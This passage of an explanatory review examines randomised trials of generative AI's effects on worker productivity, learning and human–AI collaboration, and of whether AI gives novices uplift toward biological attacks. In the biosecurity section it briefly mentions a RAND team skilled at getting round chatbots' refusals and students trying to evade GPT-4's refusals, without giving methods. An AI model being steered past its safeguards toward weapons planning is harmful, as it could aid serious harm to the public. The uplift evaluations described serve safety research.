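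The ratio of eighteen tasks to one comes from the experiment's design and may not match the ratio in consulting work. Eleven of the firm's senior executives confirmed that the tasks drew on skills that matter in the job, but this doesn't establish how often consultants meet a problem like the brand case. Because the experiment included only one such problem, its 758 participants allow a precise estimate of GPT-4's effect on performance in that case but provide very little evidence about other cases that GPT-4 would have got wrong.

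Both experiments used models from 2022 or 2023. A current model might well find the clue in the interviews, and the same trial would then show a gain. Whether AI helped or hurt is therefore specific to that model and that case. The more general finding is that the designers could produce a benefit or a loss, among the same people with the same tool, through their choice of task.

### A business adviser in Kenya

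Researchers can also let participants choose their tasks. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya through Facebook advertisements in 2023. A random half could ask a GPT-4-based adviser about whatever they liked over WhatsApp, and their questions ranged from crop pests to customers who did not pay. The rest received a standard business training guide.

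The outcome was an index of weekly and monthly revenue and profit, which the owners reported in four surveys over two months. The average effect of access was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. Otis and colleagues had planned in advance to split the owners at the median of their earlier performance, and the estimated effect was positive for one half and negative for the other.

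| Group | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| High performers | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | +15% |

The two halves are weighted equally, so the overall effect is (−0.09 + 0.19) / 2 = 0.05. An average near zero can therefore mean that a tool did nothing or that it helped some people and harmed others. The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit here because the interval for high performers includes zero. The difference between the halves is statistically significant, even after Otis and colleagues correct for also testing for differences by gender and earlier use of ChatGPT.

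### Did they bring it different problems?

In a February 2024 draft, the economists attributed the split to task choice, concluding that low performers had asked for help with harder problems. That would make the Kenya result a clear example of the weighted average, with each group choosing its own mix of tasks.

Otis and colleagues later dropped this explanation after looking more closely at the 4,810 messages owners had sent. Low and high performers sent similar numbers of messages, on similar topics, and got similar advice. The researchers also converted each owner's messages into numbers that summarise their meaning, and trained a statistical model to predict from those numbers whether the owner was in the low- or high-performing half. The model was right 49.2% of the time, no better than guessing.

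This makes a large difference in subject matter unlikely. It is weaker evidence about difficulty, because two shopkeepers can type the same question about falling sales even if one has a poor window display and the other has a new competitor next door. The confidence interval for the model's accuracy reaches 58%, so a modest difference is still possible.

The newer explanation is that low and high performers chose different suggestions from the advice. A typical owner received about two dozen. Among low performers, 41% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business, and access to the adviser raised this by about 12 percentage points. High performers showed no such increase and more often described specific changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. The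 published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, keeps this explanation.

The experiment shows that the adviser's effect differed between high performers and other owners. Judgement is a plausible reason, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Otis and colleagues looked for an explanation after seeing the result, and the owners described their changes after the adviser had begun to affect their sales. Some owners may therefore have cut prices because their sales were already falling. Although the adviser was assigned at random, high performers may have differed from other owners in more than judgement. For example, they may have had more cash to spend on changes such as buying gaming accessories.

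*Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026), a review of the field, still gives the earlier explanation. It generalizes that AI narrows gaps between workers when researchers assign the tasks and tends to widen them when people choose for themselves. Some evidence supports this pattern, including an internal Google study in which experienced developers gained more. But novices gained most in both the customer-support rollout and the Copilot experiments, which took place in people's ordinary work. How much judgement the work leaves to the user may matter more than who picked the task.

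### Time saved, as estimated from conversations

AI companies hold records of millions of tasks that people chose for themselves. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude read 100,000 conversations and made two estimates for each: how long a competent professional would need without AI, and how long the user had spent with it. The saving is

1 − (time with AI / time without AI).

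On average, Claude estimated that the tasks would take about 90 minutes without AI and that AI cut this time by about 80%. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) instead divides the time without AI by the time with AI, so an 80% saving becomes a factor of 5.

Both times are estimates. The time without AI is for a competent professional, but the user may be slower or might never have done the task by hand. The time with AI leaves out most of the work done after the conversation ends. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude and the user then spends 30 minutes correcting the result, the saving is 47%, not 80%.

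Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the true times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. This is respectable, since Claude saw only a title and a description. But doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged, so it can't show whether the estimates are too high overall. Claude did tend to overestimate, which inflates the estimated time saved.

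Even perfect estimates of time saved would cover only the tasks people chose to bring to AI. Suppose a lawyer works 40 hours a week and uses Claude for 10 hours' worth of that work, saving 80% of the time. She saves 8 hours, or 20% of her week, but we can't tell from her conversations how much AI would help with the other 30 hours.

Anthropic estimated that universal use of current models over ten years would add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. The calculation cautiously assumes no gain for types of task that never appear in the Claude conversations it studied, but it applies the estimated saving to every instance of a type that does appear. If a lawyer gives Claude standard contracts and drafts the unusual ones herself, the saving on standard contracts is applied to both. Anthropic acknowledges that people probably bring the tasks they expect Claude to help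 with most. It also notes that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in one case a loss, though with earlier models.

Like the tasks, the people in the records are unrepresentative. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computing and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4% of American jobs, while food preparation workers account for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of jobs. A researcher can correct for this by weighting each occupation by its share of the workforce instead of its share of conversations. Yin and Ogut studied estimates that link an occupation's exposure to AI with changes in employment, and this reweighting shrank them by 42 to 93%.

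No such correction is available for the choice of tasks within an occupation. It would require data on how a representative group of lawyers divides its time between standard and unusual contracts, and Yin and Ogut found none that detailed.

### Why expert users succeed more often

Usage records also seem to show who benefits. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task. An accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce could therefore count as an expert without being a programmer.

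Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for intermediate or more expert users. Verified success required hard evidence, such as a passed test, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. The comparison controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user seemed to work in software.

These success rates were measured with AI, so they don't show how much AI helped. Suppose novices would succeed 2% of the time without AI and experts 25%. If their rates with Claude Code are 15% and 30%, AI adds 13 points for novices and 5 for experts. The reported gap is therefore compatible with novices gaining most. It shows that expertise still matters when people work with an agent, but skill may be only a confounder here, not a modifier of AI's effect.

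The expertise rating creates a second problem because it comes from the same transcript used to judge success. One of its signals was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. In a session that goes badly for other reasons, a capable person may look confused, and the classifier may rate her as a novice. Some of the link between expertise and success would then result from how expertise was measured. Basing the rating only on the user's first message, or on her earlier sessions, would reduce this problem.

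In sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found that verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Experts run into trouble less often, so the problems that stop them are probably harder. The estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the lowest expertise level to the highest. Anthropic suggests that this difference may explain part of the gap in recovery. But harder problems should make recovery less likely, so this selection alone would more likely hide some of the experts' advantage.

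Who chooses to use a coding agent, and for which tasks, also affects comparisons between occupations. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. A lawyer who uses a coding agent is unusual among lawyers and has a task she thinks she can manage, so her success doesn't reliably predict how her colleagues would do.

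### Ceilings

Many studies report that novices gain most from AI. This may well be true in many of them, but two artefacts can produce the same pattern even when AI helps everyone equally.

The upper limit of a grading scale can hide how much AI helps skilled workers. Suppose graders mark reports from 1 to 7, and AI improves every report by 2 points. A novice goes from 4 to 6. An expert who would have scored 6 without AI can only rise to 7, so her measured gain is half the novice's. Random assignment does not fix this, because the limit hides the same improvement however the researcher forms the groups. If many people in the control group already score near the top, the trial reveals little about how much AI helps experts. Harder tasks would help, as would measuring completion time, although a task that takes an expert two minutes leaves little time to save.

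A tool can also look worse on average when most people already do the task well without it. In the consultants' brand case, 84.5% of people were right without AI, so AI could have raised accuracy by at most 15.5 points but could have lowered it by as much as 84.5.

Researchers sometimes cap outcomes that have no natural maximum, such as profits. Otis and colleagues capped extreme profits so that a few large businesses would not dominate the results. The average effect in Kenya was 0.05 standard deviations with the cap at the 99th percentile and −0.01 with the cap at the 95th. Neither estimate differs clearly from zero, but a lower cap would probably reduce the measured gains of the most successful owners.

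### Regression to the mean

The second artefact appears when researchers sort people by an earlier score. Any single score is part skill and part luck. The people at the bottom include some who had a bad day, and they will tend to do better next time whatever tool they use. If m is the average score and r is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill, someone who scored S can expect to score

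m + r(S − m)

on a second test of the same difficulty. In the next example, m is 50, r is 0.6, and AI adds exactly 5 points for everyone.

| | Earlier score | Later score without AI | Later score with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 40 | 44 | 49 |
| Top half | 60 | 56 | 61 |

Comparing the people with AI in each half with control participants from the same half gives the correct effect, which is 5 points for both the bottom half (49 − 44) and the top half (61 − 56). A researcher who follows only the people with AI will find that the bottom half improved by 9 points and the top half by 1, and may wrongly conclude that AI helps weak workers nine times as much.

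Regression to the mean does not explain the Kenyan result. Otis and colleagues averaged three earlier surveys, which reduces the role of luck, and compared high and low performers with separate control groups. That effect would also have made the low performers look better, but they did worse.

Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that AI improved the consultants' performance by 31% in the bottom half and 11% in the top half, but gives no comparison group for either figure. Some of the gap is regression to the mean if the percentages compare people with their own baseline, but none of it is if they compare people with control consultants in the same half. Percentages also exaggerate gains from a low starting point, but that alone could not explain the gap, because equal gains in points would require the top half to have started with scores 2.8 times as high as the bottom half's.

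When a trial splits workers into halves by baseline score, a noisy baseline can distort the result even if each half is compared with its own controls. Some able people have a bad day and end up in the bottom half, and some weaker ones end up in the top, so the halves differ less in skill than their scores suggest. If AI does help novices more, the trial will underestimate the difference.

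## Whether the gain belongs to the person or to the tool

A novice who produces expert work with AI may have become better at the job, or may have handed in something the AI could have produced without her. A trial that compares people with AI against people without it can show the same gain in both cases. Claims that AI "boosts human capability" conflate what a person produces using AI, what the AI produces alone, and what the person can do afterwards without it.

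### What each comparison answers

Let H be the average score of people who work without AI, T the average of people who work with it, and A the score of the AI alone on the same tasks. Suppose everyone later takes a test without AI. Let L₁ be the average on that test for people who had AI earlier, and L₀ the average for people who did not.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| T − H | How much does access to AI raise output? |
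| T − A | What does the person add to the AI? |
| L₁ − L₀ | How does working with AI change what people can do without it? |

The usual two-group trial measures only T and H. Here are invented scores for two firms where it would show the same 20-point gain.

| | Law firm | Accounting firm |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI (H) | 50 | 50 |
| People with AI (T) | 70 | 70 |
| AI alone (A) | 40 | 75 |
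| Later test, people who had no AI (L₀) | 50 | 50 |
| Later test, people who had AI (L₁) | 55 | 42 |

The lawyers and their AI do better together than either does alone, and the lawyers learn from using it. The accountants lower their AI's score by 5 points when they change its work, and those who use it end up less able than colleagues who don't.

Adding an AI-alone group takes little effort when the AI can attempt the whole task, but someone has to write its prompts. If the researchers write better prompts than the participants do, T − A partly measures skill at prompting.

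A later test without AI is fair only if the researchers don't use performance with AI to decide who stays in the analysis. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants fraction problems. A random group had an AI assistant, which the researchers removed before the last three problems. In the first experiment, they excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying, so the exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. On the final problems, the AI group scored 57% and the control group 74%. In a second experiment, the researchers screened people with a pretest before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

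### Fifty-two developers and an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a trial for Anthropic with 52 developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer and a program that retrieves records. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could see their code and, if asked, write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone could search the web. Afterwards, they all took a quiz on Trio without AI.

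Anthropic reports average quiz scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The paper gives a smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 27). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which may be how they learned.

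The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that AI saved no time. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, so the time limit made the measured difference smaller. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster. People without AI had lost time on general Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main trial. The hints were sensible in a study of learning Trio, but they also removed some of the work on which AI had saved time.

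The developers received a flat $150, and the researchers told them to work as fast as possible. Someone who expected to maintain the code for a year would have more reason to learn the library.

### Asking for explanations and delegating

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
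|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the developers without AI, and the other 12 averaged 33%. The experiment randomized only who had AI, and the participants chose how to use it. The difference between the two groups of AI users is therefore a correlation, with the same selection problem as a survey of users and non-users, and it doesn't establish that asking for explanations protects learning.

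Suppose that without AI the more able half of the developers would score 80% and the rest 54%, and that AI lowers everyone's score by 17 points however they use it. If the more able half ask for explanations and the rest delegate, they will score 63% and 37%. The 26-point gap is due entirely to ability. Compared with the control group's average of 67%, the developers who asked for explanations seem to have lost only 4 points, although AI lowered their scores by 17.

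The second experiment by Liu and colleagues shows a sign of this problem. Participants who said they had used AI mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, and the control group solved 77%. But the 37 people who said they had not used the assistant solved 89%. Leaving the assistant unused is very unlikely to have improved their fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. The pretest found no significant difference between the groups, but it had only three easy problems and may not have shown how people would cope with hard ones.

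Anthropic says its analysis of the patterns does not establish a causal link. To test for one, researchers would have to randomly assign how people use AI, for example by giving some of them an assistant that refuses to write code.

### A mathematics tutor with and without guardrails

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In autumn 2023 they assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for four mathematics sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam on similar problems without help.

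During practice, the control classes had only their books and notes. Some classes also had GPT Base, a plain chat tool built on GPT-4. Others had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was given the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The table adds the estimated effects to the control group's average score out of 100.

| Condition | Practice | Exam without AI |
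|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 64 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and had little effect on exam scores. A trial that measured only practice scores would have found large gains from both tools. The lower exam scores with GPT Base may mean that students learned less from the session than the control group did, not that they lost skills they already had.

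Students did not choose which of the two tools they used, so the difference in their exam scores is causal. GPT Tutor withheld answers from students and had access to correct ones, and either feature could explain why its users did better on the exam than GPT Base users. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, has some evidence on this. Where GPT Base tended to make logical errors, students did worse on the practice problem but no worse than usual on the matching exam problem. If the errors had misled them, their exam scores should have been lower too. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were copying answers without working through them.

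The working paper also includes a rough measure of how the AI performs alone. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answers, it was right 51% of the time, while students who used it scored 42 out of 100. The scores are not strictly comparable, because graders could give students partial credit and some students may not have reached every problem. But they provide no evidence that students improved on the tool's own answers.

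Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. Both tools narrowed the spread of scores during practice but not in the exam. When a trial finds that AI helps weaker people catch up, the effect may last only while they have the tool.

### A trial in which AI helped people learn

AI does not always reduce what people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some were allowed to use ChatGPT, and about two-thirds of them did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, and a week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. The students allowed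 AI also broke the rules more often on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to a third of the immediate gain. The average effect across this and other randomised experiments on learning was also positive, at 0.18 standard deviations.

The students with AI studied for as long as the others but spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. They most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, which the test covered. In the Turkish school, students used GPT Base to skip the problem-solving that the exam tested. This difference may explain the opposite results. Contractor and Reyes warn that outside a laboratory many students use AI to finish sooner, so an experiment that holds study time roughly constant may overstate how much AI helps them learn.

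### People with AI against AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most tested older systems, not generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

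Whether people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone depended on which was stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination did better by 0.46 standard deviations when people were stronger, and worse by 0.54 when the AI was. In an example from *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people with AI 69%, and people alone 55%.

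When a person reviews an AI's answers,

T − A = AI errors corrected − correct AI answers spoiled,

with both terms as shares of all answers. In the example, people might have corrected 8 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 answers and spoiled 12 of its 73 correct ones, which gives 73 + 8 − 12 = 69. If the AI improved to 95% and people kept correcting and spoiling answers at the same rates, the combination would score only about 81%. People may learn to intervene less as the AI improves, but they also have fewer errors left to catch.

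The average loss of 0.23 needs some caution because taking the better of two noisy averages sets the standard slightly too high. If people and AI are equally good and researchers have 30 observations of each, the higher average will exceed the true level by about 0.1 standard deviations. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

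Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of those results also included the performance of AI alone. In these, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). More than nine-tenths of the results therefore can't show what people added to the AI. The rest may be unrepresentative, since researchers can test AI alone only on tasks it can attempt without a person.

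Medicine has some of the clearest comparisons of people without AI, people with AI and AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2024 randomised trial of diagnosis in which the median score was 74% for physicians without GPT-4, 76% for physicians with it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) makes the same comparison in six clinical settings, and in all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it but worse than the model alone. Novices with AI have also scored below the AI alone in trials of whether AI helps people cause serious harm.

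*First, do NOHARM* (2025) found that physicians assisted by a newer model, GPT-5.4, still scored below leading models working alone, partly because they left out good advice it gave them. Answers that included every recommendation from the assistant would have scored higher than both the physicians' own answers and the assistant's.

People can still add a lot when their errors differ from the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written medical cases in which pooling diagnoses from people and AI systems gave more accurate results than either produced alone. Medical tests of this kind leave out part of the job, because someone has already examined the patient and written up the case. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* cites a coding benchmark on which the agent alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone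 18.89%, and people with the agent 31.11%.

### If the tool is always available

Few employers care whether an accountant can do long division by hand, because she will always have a calculator. The same argument could be made about skills that people no longer practise because of AI. The argument holds for a firm deciding whether an AI licence will raise output this year, and T − H is the number that firm needs.

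Bastani and colleagues answer that a calculator is reliable, whereas GPT Base gave wrong answers about half the time and students often failed to notice. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so the objection is now much weaker there. It still applies wherever a person's job is to catch the AI's errors. The developers who learned Trio with AI trailed the others most on that skill.

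The reply also fails when someone has to judge the person separately from the tool, as in hiring or certification. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two programmers can produce the same work with AI but differ in the skill they have acquired. Yao followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site with no enforced limits on AI, and linked them to the entrants of supervised contests that forbid it. The patterns were consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI alongside practice and screening out those who used it in place of practice. The reply also does not help an employer decide whether a task needs a person at all, because that depends on T − A.

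Someone who will always work with AI may still need the skills she skipped learning, because they could make her better at using it. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to learn with or without AI, then give everyone AI for a harder task. Shen and Tamkin, Bastani and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Contractor and Reyes all took the AI away for the final test, so their results don't show who would have done better with it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that company logs mostly record people using skills they already have, so the logs can't easily show this either.

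## Trials of whether AI helps people cause serious harm

When someone uses AI to prepare an attack, the danger depends on how much more they can do with AI than without it. Whether they learn anything from using it hardly matters. AI developers and research institutes have run trials, most of them about biology, to try to measure the difference AI makes.

Many leading AI companies have committed to testing their models for dangerous capabilities. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, these commitments appear in the companies' safety policies, in promises to the White House and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Government AI safety institutes publish such tests too. Most tests put questions to the model alone, which is cheap. But a model that answers hard questions about virology may be no use to a person who doesn't know what to ask, or it may only repeat what a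 search engine would find. A trial with people can check for both problems. The results matter especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because developers cannot recall them after release.

### The usual design

In these trials, researchers recruit people of a given skill level, usually novices, and randomly give half of them AI and the internet and the other half the internet alone. Both groups attempt a safe stand-in task that requires some of the same skills as a dangerous one. Experts who don't know which participants had AI then grade the results.

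*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends a stand-in task that resembles the real threat and that few people could finish without AI. If most of the control group succeeds, AI has little room to help. But if the task is so hard that almost nobody in either group succeeds, the trial will not detect a benefit. A written plan is the safest stand-in, but it leaves out all the practical work. Laboratory tasks include some of that work, but the researchers usually provide the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

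### The first trials

In 2023 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran one of the earliest randomised trials. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe 12 teams of three researchers who played attackers and wrote plans. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two chatbots. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Eight experts in biology and security then scored how workable the plans were from 1 to 9.

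The teams with AI scored 3.30 on average, and those without it scored 3.52. The difference of −0.22 had a p-value of 0.64, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1.2 to +0.8. No plan was good enough to carry out.

The trial could easily have missed a modest effect because the teams differed so much. RAND added a few teams with other backgrounds, and in one scenario three teams used the same chatbot. The team that knew little about biology or chatbots scored 1.25, the regular team 3.24, and a team skilled at getting round chatbots' refusals 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed the highest score to the team's diligent reading of scientific papers rather than to the AI. That team's plan also did not go through the formal panel discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

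OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with individuals instead of teams. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Everyone had five hours for five written tasks, and the graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

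GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a 10-point scale by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for testing many outcomes. OpenAI notes that the difference would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only outcome tested.

The larger gain among experts than among students in these figures could come from their expertise, the version of GPT-4 they used, or both. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent time trying to get round its refusals. OpenAI randomised access to GPT-4 within each group but did not randomise the version.

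In 2025, Anthropic reported larger gains from a planning trial. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes these ratios in a list of past trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but calls the ratios purely descriptive. It also lists two trials in which Anthropic found no clear benefit, one with 30 experts in 2024 and one with eight people in a laboratory in 2025.

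A ratio of 2.53 is hard to interpret without the underlying scores, because it could describe a rise from 10% to 25% or from 39% to 99%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier uplift trials for having as few as eight to ten participants. With groups that small, one unusually able person can change the ratio a lot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* makes a related criticism of the Claude 4 trial, arguing that such tests lose much of their value if outsiders can't examine the method.

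### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which took place in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 had access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 had access to the internet with AI tools blocked.

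Hong and colleagues chose completion of three core tasks as the main outcome in advance. Four people with AI finished all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Far fewer people finished than the researchers expected, so the result is compatible with AI either greatly reducing the success rate or doubling it.

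More people succeeded at individual tasks. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69% of the AI group and 55% of the control group succeeded. The p-value was 0.059 in a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62) and put the probability of any benefit at about 86%.

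The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. A few able people in the AI group could therefore put it ahead on many steps.

Participants could start some tasks only after passing an earlier one, so comparing only those who reached a later task would have reintroduced selection. Suppose 60 people pass the first task with AI and only 40 pass without it. The extra 20 are probably weaker than the rest, so among those who reach the second task, the AI group may do worse even if AI doesn't hurt their performance. Hong and colleagues avoided this in their main results by counting everyone they had assigned to each group.

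Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. The software developers in METR's study, by contrast, still believed that AI had saved them time after it had slowed them down. Cells dying in an experiment are probably clearer feedback than a programming task taking longer than it would have without AI.

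### Ten people at Los Alamos

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, published in December 2025, found a wider gap among far fewer people. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI and one without it finished at the first attempt. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about one time in four.

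After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished, but chemical analysis confirmed the protein for only three of those with AI and two of those without. A scientist briefly helped anyone who got stuck, which probably made the groups more alike if people without AI got stuck more often. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* concludes that the task was too easy to reveal much, and recommends describing how people use AI instead of testing for statistical significance. Watching people closely can show where AI helps or misleads them. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT in the project kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. But observation alone can't establish how many more people succeed because of AI.

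### Much larger gains at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing many hours for some sets. They estimated that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The table shows average scores on four of the sets.

| Problem set | Internet alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 5% | 28% |
| Questions about laboratory work with pathogens | 10% | 41% |
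| A DNA design task | 17% | 78% |
| A long virology problem | 58% | 53% |

The AI group did better on seven of the eight sets but not on the last, where the difference was not significant. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that problem. They suggest this removed much of AI's advantage, since people did not have to find the relevant literature.

Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. However, the novices could spend 90 minutes or more on a question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

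The abstract describes novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats this. But 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), not a ratio of accuracies. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so an accuracy of 5% gives odds of 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which is an accuracy of 18%, or about 3.6 times as high. The difference between the two measures grows as the control group improves. If the control group were right half the time, the same odds ratio would mean an accuracy of 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

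Zhang and colleagues randomised only part of the study. The 47 participants with technical backgrounds did the coding problems with or without AI, assigned at random. The other ten answered about 200 written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with the internet alone. Each person served as their own comparison, but something they learned from AI on one question might help them on the next without it, which would shrink the measured difference between the two conditions. The results for six of the eight sets of tasks come from these ten people, and asking them more questions would not make them more representative of novices in general.

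### Why the gains may not reach the bench

The laboratory and computer trials both used leading models from 2025, so better AI is unlikely to explain their different results. The tasks differed much more. A novice at a computer can submit a correct answer copied from the AI, but a novice in a laboratory has to turn that answer into something that works and may make mistakes in the physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

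AI also gave bad advice on some of the laboratory work. In the DNA assembly task, participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to request the right ones. The models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and a novice is unlikely to spot such errors.

The control group in the lab trial had good alternatives to AI. Videos can demonstrate a technique, and participants could repeat a failed task as often as they liked for eight weeks. Half of the participants had also studied a biological science. Most of the ten people who answered questions in Zhang's study had backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, so they may have had more to gain from an AI that could explain biology.

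Scoring explains some of the contrast too. In several of the multiple-choice sets, an answer counted only if the participant picked every correct statement and no wrong one. Suppose a question has six statements and a novice judges each one correctly 60% of the time. If the judgements are independent, she gets the whole question right with probability

0.60⁶ = 5%.

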